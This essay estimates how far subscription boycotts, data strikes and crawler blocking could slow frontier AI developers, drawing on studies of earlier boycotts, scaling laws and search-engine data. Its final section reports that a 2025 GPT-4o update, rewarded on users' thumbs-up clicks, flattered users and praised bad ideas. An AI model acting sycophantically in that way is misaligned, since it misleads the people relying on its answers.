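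A free user may also start paying later. If one free user in fifty would have paid $20 a month for a year, OpenAI loses another $4.80 on average when a free user leaves. It also loses their conversations, which may help it improve its models. And it has fewer users to show investors, who might worry about the drop even if serving fewer people saved money.

A heavy free user who leaves OpenAI could help it do slightly more research if it is short of chips, but could hurt it on balance if it is about to raise money and user growth is slowing. Someone who wants to reduce OpenAI's research budget can be much more confident that cancelling a paid plan will do so, especially a plan they rarely use.

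Unused plans are a large source of income for subscription companies. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research describes a study which found that subscribers were much more likely to cancel when they had to make an active choice to continue, for instance because their payment card had been replaced. The researchers estimated that companies earned 85 per cent more from an average plan than if customers had made an active decision every month. A campaign that reminds people to check their subscriptions can therefore cost a company money even if few of them care about the politics. When someone cancels a forgotten plan, the company also saves nothing on computing, because the subscriber wasn't using it.

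### What can one person expect to achieve?

One $20 plan accounts for about one two-hundred-millionth of OpenAI's revenue. Under the table's generous assumptions, cancelling it for a year would delay the frontier by 0.15 seconds. If each assumed effect were half as large, the delay would be about 0.02 seconds.

One cancelled subscription almost never changes how many chips OpenAI orders, but a small chance of a large cut can have the same average effect as a small, certain cut. Suppose OpenAI cuts its chip orders by $24 million each time 100,000 people cancel. Someone who has no idea how many others have cancelled has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering a cut, so the expected reduction from cancelling is $24 million ÷ 100,000, or $240.

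The philosopher Mark Budolfson has objected to this kind of argument as applied to giving up meat. He argues that large suppliers have so much slack that a single purchase may be much less likely to change their orders than the average suggests. The objection seems stronger for OpenAI, because a few thousand cancellations are hard to distinguish from normal changes in sales, and its savings can cover a much larger loss. A cancellation is more likely to matter if OpenAI is close to missing a target that investors care about, but an ordinary customer can't know when that is.

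A person can have a larger effect by persuading an organisation to cancel than by cancelling their own subscription. At the University of Edinburgh, 500 people signed a request to cancel a contract worth more than $1 million a year, according to QuitGPT's organisers. That is about as much revenue as 4,200 people on $20-a-month plans bring in. If the university ended the contract, frontier developers would lose an average of about $2,000 a year per signature, unless the university bought a similar service from another of them.

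### Boycotts of wine, beans, beer and cars

Researchers have measured boycotts of other products more carefully. The hard part is estimating how much a company would have sold without the boycott.

In 2003 many Americans called for a boycott of French wine because France opposed the invasion of Iraq. Chavis and Leslie (2009), in *Consumer Boycotts*, studied weekly wine sales in four American cities and estimated that the boycott reduced sales of French wine by 26 per cent at its peak and by 13 per cent over the six months it lasted. Ashenfelter, Ciccarella and Shatz (2007), in *French Wine and the U.S. Boycott of 2003*, found no effect once they accounted for the long-term decline in French wine sales and the drop early every year after the winter holidays, when Americans buy a lot of champagne.

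This disagreement is a good reason to be careful with ChatGPT's figures, which also come from a time when ChatGPT was already losing market share.

Businesses may respond to politics too. *Freedom Fries* (Michaels and Zhi, 2010) estimated that trade between the United States and France fell by about 9 per cent after relations worsened, and that trade in goods companies use to make other products probably fell by about 8 per cent. Business customers matter much more to OpenAI and Anthropic than individual subscribers do, so a fall of this size in their business contracts would cost more than all of QuitGPT's claimed cancellations.

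A boycott can even increase sales. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, which sells beans and other Latin American foods, praised President Trump. Some people called for a boycott, while Trump's supporters encouraged each other to buy Goya. In *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2023) used household purchase records and found that sales rose by 22 per cent, mainly because people in strongly Republican counties bought Goya for the first time. The increase disappeared within three weeks. They found no clear fall in sales in strongly Democratic counties or among Latino customers, who were Goya's most important buyers.

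Bud Light's losses were much larger and lasted longer. In April 2023 many conservatives stopped buying the beer after the brand sponsored a social media post by Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer. The same three researchers reported in *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (2024) that sales over the next three months were about 28 per cent lower than in the same months of earlier years. Modelo Especial, which a different company sells in the United States, soon replaced Bud Light as the best-selling beer there. But Bud Light's owner, Anheuser-Busch InBev, sells many beers in many countries, and in the second quarter of 2023 its worldwide revenue grew by 7.2 per cent even though its American revenue fell by 10.5 per cent.

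The largest estimate concerns Tesla. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, by the Yale economists Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025), uses monthly car registrations by county to compare how sales changed in more Democratic and more Republican parts of America. It estimates that Tesla would have sold 67 to 83 per cent more cars between October 2022 and April 2025, or 1 to 1.26 million more, without the reaction to Elon Musk's political activities. By this estimate, Tesla lost 40 to 45 per cent of the sales it would otherwise have made.

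The estimate assumes that Tesla's sales would have developed similarly in both kinds of county if Musk had stayed out of politics. If Democratic areas would have switched to other electric cars anyway, for instance because rivals released models that appealed more to buyers there, the estimate is too high, though even half of it would be a very large loss.

### Why did some losses last?

Bud Light's customers could buy a similar beer at a similar price, and many of them belonged to the group that was angry with the company. By contrast, many of the people angry with Goya had never bought its beans, and its regular customers liked the product enough to stay. People don't buy cars every week, but for more than two years Musk kept giving Tesla's buyers new reasons to avoid the company.

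ChatGPT is more like Bud Light in how easily people can switch. Bregman makes this a central argument for the boycott, contrasting it with the campaign to delete Facebook, which asked people to give up their photos and groups. Anthropic also added a way for Claude to import what another chatbot remembers about a user. Once people cancel, habit works against OpenAI because they would have to sign up again to return.

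But OpenAI can win customers back by releasing a better model more easily than Anheuser-Busch can by improving Bud Light. Most of OpenAI's customers also live outside the United States or have little interest in the politics of OpenAI's president. Its competitors may lose their appeal too. Anthropic gained customers after its dispute with the Pentagon, but a later scandal could drive them away.

### Did people stop buying the product altogether?

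Most of the people who gave up Bud Light seem to have bought other beer. Gillingham and colleagues estimate that Tesla's losses raised sales of other companies' electric and hybrid cars by 17 to 22 per cent. But rivals didn't replace all of the lost electric car sales, because some buyers chose hybrids or other cars that use petrol. They also found that the reaction against Musk slowed California's progress towards its target for zero-emission vehicles. A boycott of one company can slightly reduce sales of a whole type of product if that company's product is hard to replace exactly.

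The same could happen in AI if some people who leave ChatGPT decide they don't need a chatbot. But the easier it is to replace ChatGPT, the less likely this is.

In *Resist and Unsubscribe*, Galloway (2026) originally asked people to cancel both ChatGPT and Claude. He argued that a fall of just 2 per cent in OpenAI's revenue would make a difference, and that lower spending on AI could also hurt Nvidia and Microsoft. At OpenAI's size in late 2026, a 2 per cent fall would take about four million cancellations. By September the Resist and Unsubscribe website listed ChatGPT but not Claude among its main targets, and recommended QuitGPT to people who wanted to take only one action.

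Companies also cancel chatbots for reasons unrelated to politics. The Information reported that among more than 30,000 businesses that use cards from the payments company Ramp, the share paying for AI fell from 42.5 to 42 per cent in one month. Some had found cheaper or free chatbots. Yet these businesses' total spending on AI kept rising, because others were paying more to use models in their own software. A boycott would have to outweigh this growth to reduce total spending on AI.

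### When companies give in without losing much

OpenAI changed its Pentagon contract within days of the first protests, long before cancellations could have affected its finances. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company shouldn't have rushed the deal, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. He said OpenAI would amend it to rule out domestic surveillance of American citizens. Employees and journalists had also criticised the deal, so the change can't be attributed to the boycott alone.

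Disney suspended Jimmy Kimmel's television show in September 2025 and brought it back in less than a week, after people cancelled their subscriptions in protest. Activists began boycotting Nestlé in 1977 over how it sold baby milk in poor countries, and called off the boycott only in 1984, after the company agreed to follow the World Health Organization's rules. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 and found that companies were more likely to give in when the boycott received a lot of press coverage and their reputation had already suffered.

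Some famous boycotts succeeded partly because of a court ruling. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, boycotted the city's segregated buses for 381 days from December 1955. Galloway estimates that the bus system lost about $3,000 a day, or $1.1 million in all. Segregation on the buses ended after the Supreme Court ruled it unconstitutional, so the losses were only one of the pressures.

Disney and OpenAI gave in to demands that would hurt them less than the damage to their reputations. Disney had to put a popular show back on the air, and OpenAI could amend its contract and keep it. Stopping work on better models would cost OpenAI far more, because its customers could leave for rivals' better models and its investors expect rapid growth. Four million cancellations would cost it about $1 billion a year, while a pause that its rivals didn't join could put most of its $50 billion at risk.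 A boycott might persuade OpenAI to support a law that slows every developer equally, but it would need to be many times larger to make OpenAI stop alone.

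## Can authors and websites withhold enough data to hold back training?

Authors and websites have withheld far too little text to slow frontier AI. In January 2025, websites that refused AI crawlers (programs that visit web pages and copy them) supplied about 8 per cent of one large collection of web text. Small models trained without those pages did about as well on tests of general knowledge as models trained with them. A developer that lost a random tenth of its text could compensate by using about 6 per cent more computing power in training. Withholding text seems to do more damage in specialised fields such as medicine.

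### Data strikes against a film website

People on a data strike can browse privately, stop writing reviews or, where the law allows, delete data they supplied earlier. *Data Leverage* (2020) points out that deletion only weakens a model if the company retrains or discards it. Regulators can sometimes force a company to do so. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. People can also corrupt their data instead of withholding it, but if a company detects and removes the corrupted data, the effect is the same as a strike.

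*Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) simulated strikes and boycotts against a film recommendation system, using a million ratings by 6,040 people. Strikers deleted their ratings but kept using the system, which could then show them only the films with the best average ratings. Boycotters deleted their ratings and left. The researchers counted a film as a hit if a person had given it at least four stars, and measured what share of all hits the system picked out.

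With everyone's data, the system found 77.4 per cent of the hits. A boycott by 30 per cent of users reduced this to 53.9 per cent, while a strike by the same number reduced it only to 76.7 per cent. But even a system with no data on individual taste would have scored only 1.4 points lower than the full one, so the strike's 0.7-point drop removed half the benefit of personal recommendations. Vincent and colleagues note that personal recommendations were worth about $1 billion in revenue to Netflix.

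Strikes did less damage when the system had more data. With 20 times as many ratings, a 30 per cent strike destroyed 37 per cent of the benefit instead of 50 per cent. Most of that loss fell on the strikers. People who hadn't joined lost only 4 per cent of their benefit, compared with 25 per cent in the smaller system. In the larger system, 77 per cent of users would have had to strike for non-strikers to lose 25 per cent.

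A strike by a group with unusual tastes can harm similar users more than other users. When half of the users under 18 went on strike, the remaining under-18s lost a share of their hits nine times as large as everyone else's loss, although both losses were well below 1 per cent.

Users can also give their data to a competitor. Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, simulated people giving their data to a small rival of a large company. In all four tasks they tested, data from 20 per cent of users brought the rival at least 80 per cent of the way to the best possible performance. Giving data to a rival could weaken OpenAI, but only by speeding up another developer.

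### Why is a language model harder to starve?

A film website needs your ratings to recommend films to you, but a chatbot can answer your questions without having been trained on anything you wrote. The largest effect in the film simulation, the loss to the strikers themselves, therefore mostly disappears. The effect on everyone else remains, but it was already small with 20 million ratings, and developers of language models use trillions of words.

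Published text is also hard to withdraw. Newspapers quote each other, and other websites copy whole articles, so a developer that avoids a newspaper's site may still collect much of the paper's reporting elsewhere. Users can more easily withhold chat logs and clicks, because they supply them directly to the developer.

Website owners usually refuse crawlers through robots.txt, a file that lists which automated visitors may read which pages. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined a large collection of images and captions from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, yet about 353,000 of the source websites' robots.txt files mentioned it by name. The researchers suspect that owners added these rules too late, after Common Crawl had already saved their pages. A developer can keep using the old copies, but it will miss whatever those websites publish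 later.

### How much text have websites withheld?

Websites' refusals to admit AI crawlers rose sharply after OpenAI and Google published the names of their crawlers in 2023. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 websites behind three widely used collections of training text. It counted text as restricted if its website completely shut out at least one of several AI developers and web archives. Restricted text rose from about 1 per cent of the collections in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 per cent in April 2024. Among the largest websites, the share rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent, and news websites restricted nearly 45 per cent of their text.

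No single developer faced all of these restrictions. In one collection, the largest websites barred OpenAI's crawlers from 26 per cent of their text, but Google's AI crawler from only 10 per cent. Many more websites forbid crawling or AI training in their terms of service, and such terms covered 45 per cent of the text in that collection. Longpre and colleagues say that most crawlers ignore these terms, although the terms may help a website's owner in court.

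Later counts mostly cover websites instead of text. By late summer 2025, 10.6 per cent of the million most popular websites and 25.2 per cent of the top thousand completely blocked OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). Slightly fewer blocked Anthropic's and Google's crawlers.

Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) found that 12.7 per cent of leading websites refused AI crawlers by name, while another 27.2 per cent refused all bots except those they had specifically allowed. Zyte sells web scraping services, and its second figure looks high, since only 4 per cent of the top million websites had blocked Google's search crawler a year earlier. However, many of the sites in that 27.2 per cent may have made exceptions for search engines.

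Some website owners are also letting crawlers back in. Rules that explicitly allow GPTBot tripled in the year to September 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *We Analyzed robots.txt Across Cloudflare's Network* (2026). These owners may have signed licences or want ChatGPT to mention them.

The biggest change could come from Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for nearly a fifth of the internet. In July 2025, the company announced that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they paid (*Content Independence Day*, 2025). A year later, it said that from 15 September 2026 it would block training crawlers on every page that carries advertising unless the owner opted in (The Next Web, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline*, 2026). It also plans to base payments on how often AI systems use a page instead of how often they copy it, because a developer can use an article a thousand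 times after copying it once (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

Google's main crawler, Googlebot, collects pages both for the search engine and for AI. *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* explains that Cloudflare applies the strictest setting to such crawlers, so a website owner who blocks training would also block Googlebot. The site might then disappear from Google's search results, a risk many publishers can't take.

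### Do the crawlers obey?

Robots.txt is only a request, which crawlers can ignore. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, changed the file's rules on a university's websites and spent 40 days tracking 130 bots that identified themselves. The bots complied less often when the rules were stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

AI bots also seem to be ignoring robots.txt more often. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13 per cent of their requests did so in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3 per cent. Digiday reported that the share had reached 30 per cent by the fourth quarter. TollBit sells websites a way to charge bots, so it benefits when website owners distrust robots.txt.

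These figures overstate how often developers take training text against the owner's wishes, because they include bots that fetch a page to answer one user's question. TollBit found that about 15 per cent of these page-fetching bots in Europe reached forbidden pages in the first half of 2026, a figure that excludes training crawlers (PPC Land (2026)).

Website owners can also block crawlers from loading their pages, which works better than asking companies not to crawl them. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that about a quarter of reputable news websites appeared to block Anthropic's main crawler this way. A crawler can still get through by imitating a human visitor.

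Training crawls fell by about 15 per cent between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. Blocking by websites may have contributed, but developers may also have had less need to recopy pages they already had.

### Models trained without the missing pages

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested what developers lose when they respect websites' refusals to let AI crawlers in. They trained two models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns during training. One model learned from a collection of educational web pages, and the other from the same collection without the websites that had refused AI crawlers by January 2025. Removing those websites reduced the amount of text by 8 per cent.

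On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5 per cent and the model trained without the withheld data averaged 42.8 per cent. That lead came from a single test, without which the model trained on everything would have been ahead by a similarly small 0.3 points.

The researchers then removed 1,158 news publishers, which took away another 4 per cent of the text. The average hardly changed, at 42.6 per cent, and the model did no worse on questions about politics or recent facts. Copies on other websites help to explain this. Passages that matched New York Times articles appeared in 0.35 per cent of documents in the full collection, and in 0.27 per cent after the researchers removed the newspaper's own website and the others that refused.

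Excluding medical websites, however, did lower a model's scores. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), none of them from websites that had opted out, and continued training it with and without the medical websites in that group. Including them raised its score on medical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0 per cent and on public health and science from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding back news or mathematics and science websites made no consistent difference.

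The medical gain was much less clear in a model trained on only 90 billion tokens before this extra training. A model may need to learn the basics before specialised text helps it, in which case withholding could hurt frontier models more than these small ones. In the general knowledge test, both models were trained on 100 billion tokens, so the training data that excluded refused pages had other pages in their place. The test therefore shows the effect on a developer with text to spare, whereas one that had already used everything else would have no replacement.

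If every author who hadn't given permission in advance withheld their work, developers could still train on text that is out of copyright or that its owners let anyone reuse. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-terabyte collection of such text, including research papers, government documents, old books and computer code, and two 7-billion-parameter models trained on it.

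The model trained on one trillion tokens beat older models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests. It was especially good at coding but worse at everyday common sense, possibly because its training data contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport.

Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, a slightly larger model trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. It also used far more computing power, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of its lead came from having more text. Still, even if all other text became unavailable, developers could build reasonably good models, and they would lose least in programming, the skill that matters most for automating AI research. Nobody has shown that they could build a frontier model without it.

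### What is a tenth of the text worth?

Researchers use scaling laws to predict how well a model will do from its size and the amount of text it reads. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

*prediction error = 1.69 + 406 ÷ (parameters)^0.34 + 411 ÷ (tokens)^0.28*

Prediction error measures how badly a model guesses the next token in a text. One part of this error is unavoidable, because nobody can always guess what a writer will say next. The other two parts shrink as the model gets larger and is trained on more text.

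Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives it a predicted error of 1.82. Only 0.084 of that error depends on the amount of training data. Removing a random tenth of the data would have raised that part by 3 per cent, and the total error by about 0.0025, or 0.14 per cent.

Meta could have made up for losing 10 per cent of its training tokens by making the model 18 per cent larger. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the larger model would need 1.06 times as much compute (1.18 × 0.9). The table gives the same calculation for other losses. The last column shows how long a developer would take to acquire the extra compute if its compute grows fourfold a year.

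| Text lost at random | Model size needed | Training compute needed | Wait for the extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.02 times | 1.005 times | 1 day |
| 10% | 1.18 times | 1.06 times | 16 days |
| 25% | 1.6 times | 1.2 times | 7 to 8 weeks |
| 50% | 4.3 times | 2.2 times | 6½ months |
| 90% | No size is enough | – | – |

If Cloudflare's blocking removed all the text on the fifth of the internet it serves, including old copies, the loss would be close to that in the 25 per cent row. In practice, it would be much smaller.

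These waits are probably overestimates. A developer could move some compute from experiments to its final training run, which uses only a small share of its research compute. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI also re-estimated the scaling law in 2024 and found that model size matters more, relative to the amount of text, than the original estimates implied. By their numbers, Meta could have lost half of its text without needing more training compute, although the model would have been nearly twice as large and so more expensive to run.

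The calculation assumes that the withheld text is much like the rest. If every medical journal withheld its articles, the average error would barely change, but the model could lack facts that doctors need.

### When would text run out?

Withheld text matters more once developers have no other text to replace it. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that the public web contains about 300 trillion tokens of useful human-written text, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to run out of this text between 2026 and 2032.

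Qwen3 was trained in 2025 on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the central estimate of 300 trillion tokens of available text. If the largest training datasets grow between twofold and fourfold a year from there, they will reach 300 trillion tokens between late 2026 and the spring of 2028. At threefold growth, withholding a tenth of all text would make datasets reach the limit only five weeks sooner, and withholding half would make them reach it seven or eight months sooner.

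Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), estimated how much this helps:

*useful text = unique text × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−repeats/15))]*

Training on the same text four times is worth about as much as training once on 3.7 times as much unique text, so the repeated passes are almost as useful as fresh text. After that the gains shrink, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times the unique text. A developer that lost half of its text could train on the other half twice and have the equivalent of 98 per cent of what it had before.

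Repetition would not be enough for a developer limited to openly licensed text. The Common Pile holds roughly 2 trillion tokens, so by this formula even endless repetition would be worth less than 32 trillion fresh tokens, fewer than Qwen3 was trained on. Kandpal and colleagues already had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to train on 2 trillion tokens, because they relied more heavily on the best sources. The formula comes from models of up to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently to repetition.

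AI can also write new training text. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models get worse if each generation learns only from the previous one's output, because they gradually lose rare words and facts. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that developers can largely prevent this by keeping the original text and adding the artificial text to it. Artificial text can explain known facts in new ways, which helps a model learn them, but it can't supply the results of a medical trial that the model writing it wasn't trained on.

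For mathematics and programming, developers can replace written explanations with practice, by giving a model problems whose answers a computer can check and rewarding it for correct answers. DeepSeek did this with R1-Zero in early 2025, without showing it any worked solutions during this stage. The model's score on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. DeepSeek had first trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, so practice didn't fully replace ordinary text. Practice also works less well for questions whose answers a computer can't easily check, such as which treatment is best for a patient.

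Authors who withhold their work can do little to slow this kind of training, on which frontier developers increasingly rely.

### What does permission cost?

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors comes to about $3,000 per book for nearly half a million books. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending $1.5 billion on compute and infrastructure every two weeks. The settlement equals 2 per cent of the $70.7 billion in compute and lease payments due over the following year. If Anthropic had paid for it by permanently buying 2 per cent less compute, rather than from savings, it would have fallen behind by about five days.

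The settlement was over Anthropic's library of pirated books, not over training. The judge, William Alsup, had ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic could legally train on books it had bought, but not keep pirated ones. Another American judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case that month, but suggested that authors could win with better evidence that AI reduces their sales. A Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed the copyright of songwriters whose lyrics its models had memorised. If more courts took this view, developers would have to license much more of what they use.

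Licences have been cheap so far. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, agreed in 2024 to license its articles to OpenAI for a reported $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year. This is 0.1 per cent of OpenAI's latest annualised revenue. Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, said it expected about $75 million from AI companies in 2024, so even specialised publishers are willing to sell.

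Paying everyone whose writing is used in training would cost much more. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that this would cost billions of dollars for one training collection, even at low wages. If Anthropic had to pay $5 billion every year and took all of it from the $70.7 billion it owes for computing, it would have 7 per cent less compute and fall behind by less than three weeks. A university or a small company might have to give up training altogether.

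A court could do more damage by ordering a developer to destroy a model trained on copied work. The Federal Trade Commission has ordered this kind of destruction in a facial recognition case. The developer would lose the revenue from that model and need weeks or months to train a replacement without the disputed text. If it still had the necessary chips and enough other text, most of the delay would come from repeating the training.

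## How much do developers depend on data from their users?

AI developers would probably lose little capability if half of their users stopped letting them train on their chats. Search engines need much less user data than they have. By one estimate, if Bing lost half of its search data, the share of searches in which people click its top result would fall from 23.5 to 22.9 per cent. Anthropic also became a frontier developer before it began training on ordinary consumer chats. User data is harder to replace for rare tasks and for training AI agents, because developers struggle to simulate how people react to an agent's work.

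### What do developers learn from their users?

Developers learn from conversations what people want from a chatbot and how they ask for it. When a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or writes "no, I meant the other file", the developer also learns whether an answer was good. Agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as repairing a program, leave a record of what they tried and whether the user kept the result. Feedbagel's *Anthropic Updates Consumer Terms to Allow User Data for AI Model Training* quotes Anthropic as saying the session offers valuable signals for similar tasks when a programmer fixes code with Claude.

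Developers also test new models on their users. OpenAI gives a promising model to a small number of users before release and compares their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. These tests don't need many people. If users normally approve of half of the answers, a test with 10,000 people in each group, each rating one answer, can usually detect a difference of two percentage points. ChatGPT could lose nearly all of its 1.2 billion weekly users and still run such tests.

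### From a conversation to a better model

Developers use most user data after the first stage of training, in which the model learns from published text. They select the conversations they may use and remove or disguise personal details. They can then train the model to imitate good answers, or use people's ratings to teach it which answers people prefer.

To learn from preferences, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score. They adjust the scores until they predict people's choices as well as possible:

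*chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))*

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the reward model predicts that 73 per cent of people will prefer A. The chatbot then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A limited number of human judgements can therefore guide training on many more answers.

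In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI needed customers to supply realistic prompts, and most of the roughly 33,000 prompts came from them. But it paid about 40 contractors to rank the answers. People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

Developers use far more data now, but they can still buy judgements. At $100 each, 33,000 expert judgements would cost OpenAI $3.3 million, about as much revenue as it makes in 35 minutes.

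### Do more users lead to a better product and still more users?

Some economists think that user data can keep a leading company ahead, because more users supply more data, which improves the product and attracts still more users. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a model by Prüfer and Schottmüller in which a company with more user data can innovate more cheaply. It can therefore quickly copy any improvement by a smaller rival, so investors have little reason to fund the rival.

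If this is true of AI, a boycott could do more damage than its first wave of cancellations suggests, because each loss of users would make the model worse and drive away more of them. Suppose that for every 100 users who leave, the loss of their data makes another 100 × *k* leave, and so on. The total is then:

*total loss of users = first loss ÷ (1 − k)*

The developer would eventually lose 20 per cent from a boycott by 10 per cent of users if *k* were 0.5, and 10.1 per cent if *k* were 0.01.

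For search engines, *k* seems to be close to 0.01. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recorded the searches of 2,354 Americans and paid some of them to try Bing. They combined the results with Bing's records to model competition between Bing and Google. In their model, the feedback from data increased the effect of other changes on market share by only about 1 per cent. The model also predicts that Google's share of desktop searches would stay at 88.9 per cent if Google had to share its data with Bing.

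The feedback is weak partly because people hardly respond to the quality of search results. Allcott and colleagues secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants, who rated the results worse. Bing's share in this group was 3.4 percentage points lower than among other participants, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a 9-point fall.

OpenAI's disappointing sales after GPT-6.2 suggest that chatbot users may care more about quality, and programmers can easily compare two models on the same task. Even so, ChatGPT had the most users and lost market share to Gemini and Grok. Google had plenty of data from its other products, but xAI gained share after starting with far less.

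### How much worse do products get with less data?

Under pressure from European privacy regulators, Yahoo cut how long it kept identifiable search records from 13 months to 3 in December 2008, and Bing went from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, checked whether British users then had to repeat their searches more often. They compared how often people went from each search engine to another search page, and used the search engines that hadn't changed their rules to account for other trends.

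They found no significant change at either company. The average search page in their data received 0.85 per cent of the clicks leaving a search engine. The Bing result rules out an increase of more than about 0.03 percentage points, but the Yahoo result is much less precise and is consistent with an increase of 0.22 points, a quarter of the average.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The companies mostly removed details that could identify a person, such as internet addresses, and could keep the searches themselves. They also gave up their oldest records, which were probably the least useful. Tucker has received research funding from Google, which argues that extra data soon stops helping.

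Allcott and colleagues measured the value of data more directly. They followed 43,991 searches that nobody had typed into Bing in the previous year, and tracked how often people clicked the top result as Bing collected more data on each search. Interest in a search can fade as news gets old, so they counted only improvements that came from Bing changing its top result.

Each doubling of the data raised the click rate by about the same amount. With Google's data, Bing's rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent. Their equation can also be used in reverse, to estimate what Bing would lose with less data:

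*click rate = 7.8% + 15.7% × (share of data kept)^0.054*

| Data Bing loses on every search | People who click the top result |
|---|---|
| None | 23.5% |
| 10% | 23.4% |
| 50% | 22.9% |
| 90% | 21.7% |
| 99% | 20.0% |

These estimates of the losses may be slightly too high, because the same equation gives Bing a bigger gain from Google's data than Allcott and colleagues report. They call this part of their work speculative because it relies on strong assumptions and uses only new searches.

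Amazon's sales forecasts show a similar pattern. Patrick Bajari and colleagues reported in 2019 that Amazon predicted a product's weekly sales better the longer it had sold the product, but that each extra week helped less than the last. Data on more products of the same kind made almost no difference. Forecasts also improved over the years with the same amount of data, probably because Amazon's methods and computers got better.

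### Why rare requests are different

After a million people have searched for "weather", one more search for it gives a search engine almost no new information, but a third search for a question that only two people have typed can give it a lot.

Klein and colleagues tested this with Cliqz, a small German search engine, in April 2020. Cliqz produced results for 5,000 searches with all of its data and with 11 smaller amounts, down to a thousandth of the total, without changing its algorithm. Human judges rated the results for 493 of these searches without knowing which search engine had produced them.

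Cliqz needed only a fifth of its data to get its best results for popular searches, and these results were about as good as Google's. Its results for rare searches were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all of its data. Rare searches made up 74 per cent of traffic, so a small company could do well on every popular search and still give users poor results most of the time.

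The experiment may understate the damage from losing data, because Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm on the smaller amounts. But Cliqz was tiny, and a search it received once a week might reach Google hundreds of times. Large companies receive fewer rare requests, which helps to explain why Allcott and colleagues found such small effects at Bing.

A small company can also suffer when it loses access to another company's data. Klein and colleagues describe an experiment by Lei, Chen and Sen in which a Chinese search engine stopped using the market leader's search suggestions for some of its own users. Clicks on its suggestions fell by 4.6 per cent.

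Chatbots probably depend less on user data than Cliqz did, even though almost every conversation is unique, because language models are much better at applying what they learn from one request to another. A correction to one Python program can help with thousands of others. This probably works less well in fields where few people use chatbots and little has been published.

### Anthropic before and after it trained on chats

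Until 2025, Anthropic, unlike its competitors, didn't train its models on consumer chats, according to heise online's *Opt-out required*. It made exceptions, such as for feedback that users chose to send. Claude was already one of the best models for programming by then, so a developer can reach the frontier without training on most of its users' conversations.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave people on its free, Pro and Max plans until 8 October 2025 to decide whether to let Anthropic train on their new chats and coding sessions, including those in Claude Code. If they allow it, Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years instead of 30 days. Anthropic evidently expects the data to be useful, but it hasn't published a comparison of models trained with and without it.

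### When users' ratings made ChatGPT worse

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and praised bad ideas. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward in training. People often like answers that agree with them, so the model could score better by being agreeable than by being right.

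OpenAI wrote that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports. Some expert testers had noticed that the model seemed slightly off. But OpenAI went ahead because users in the trial liked it, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

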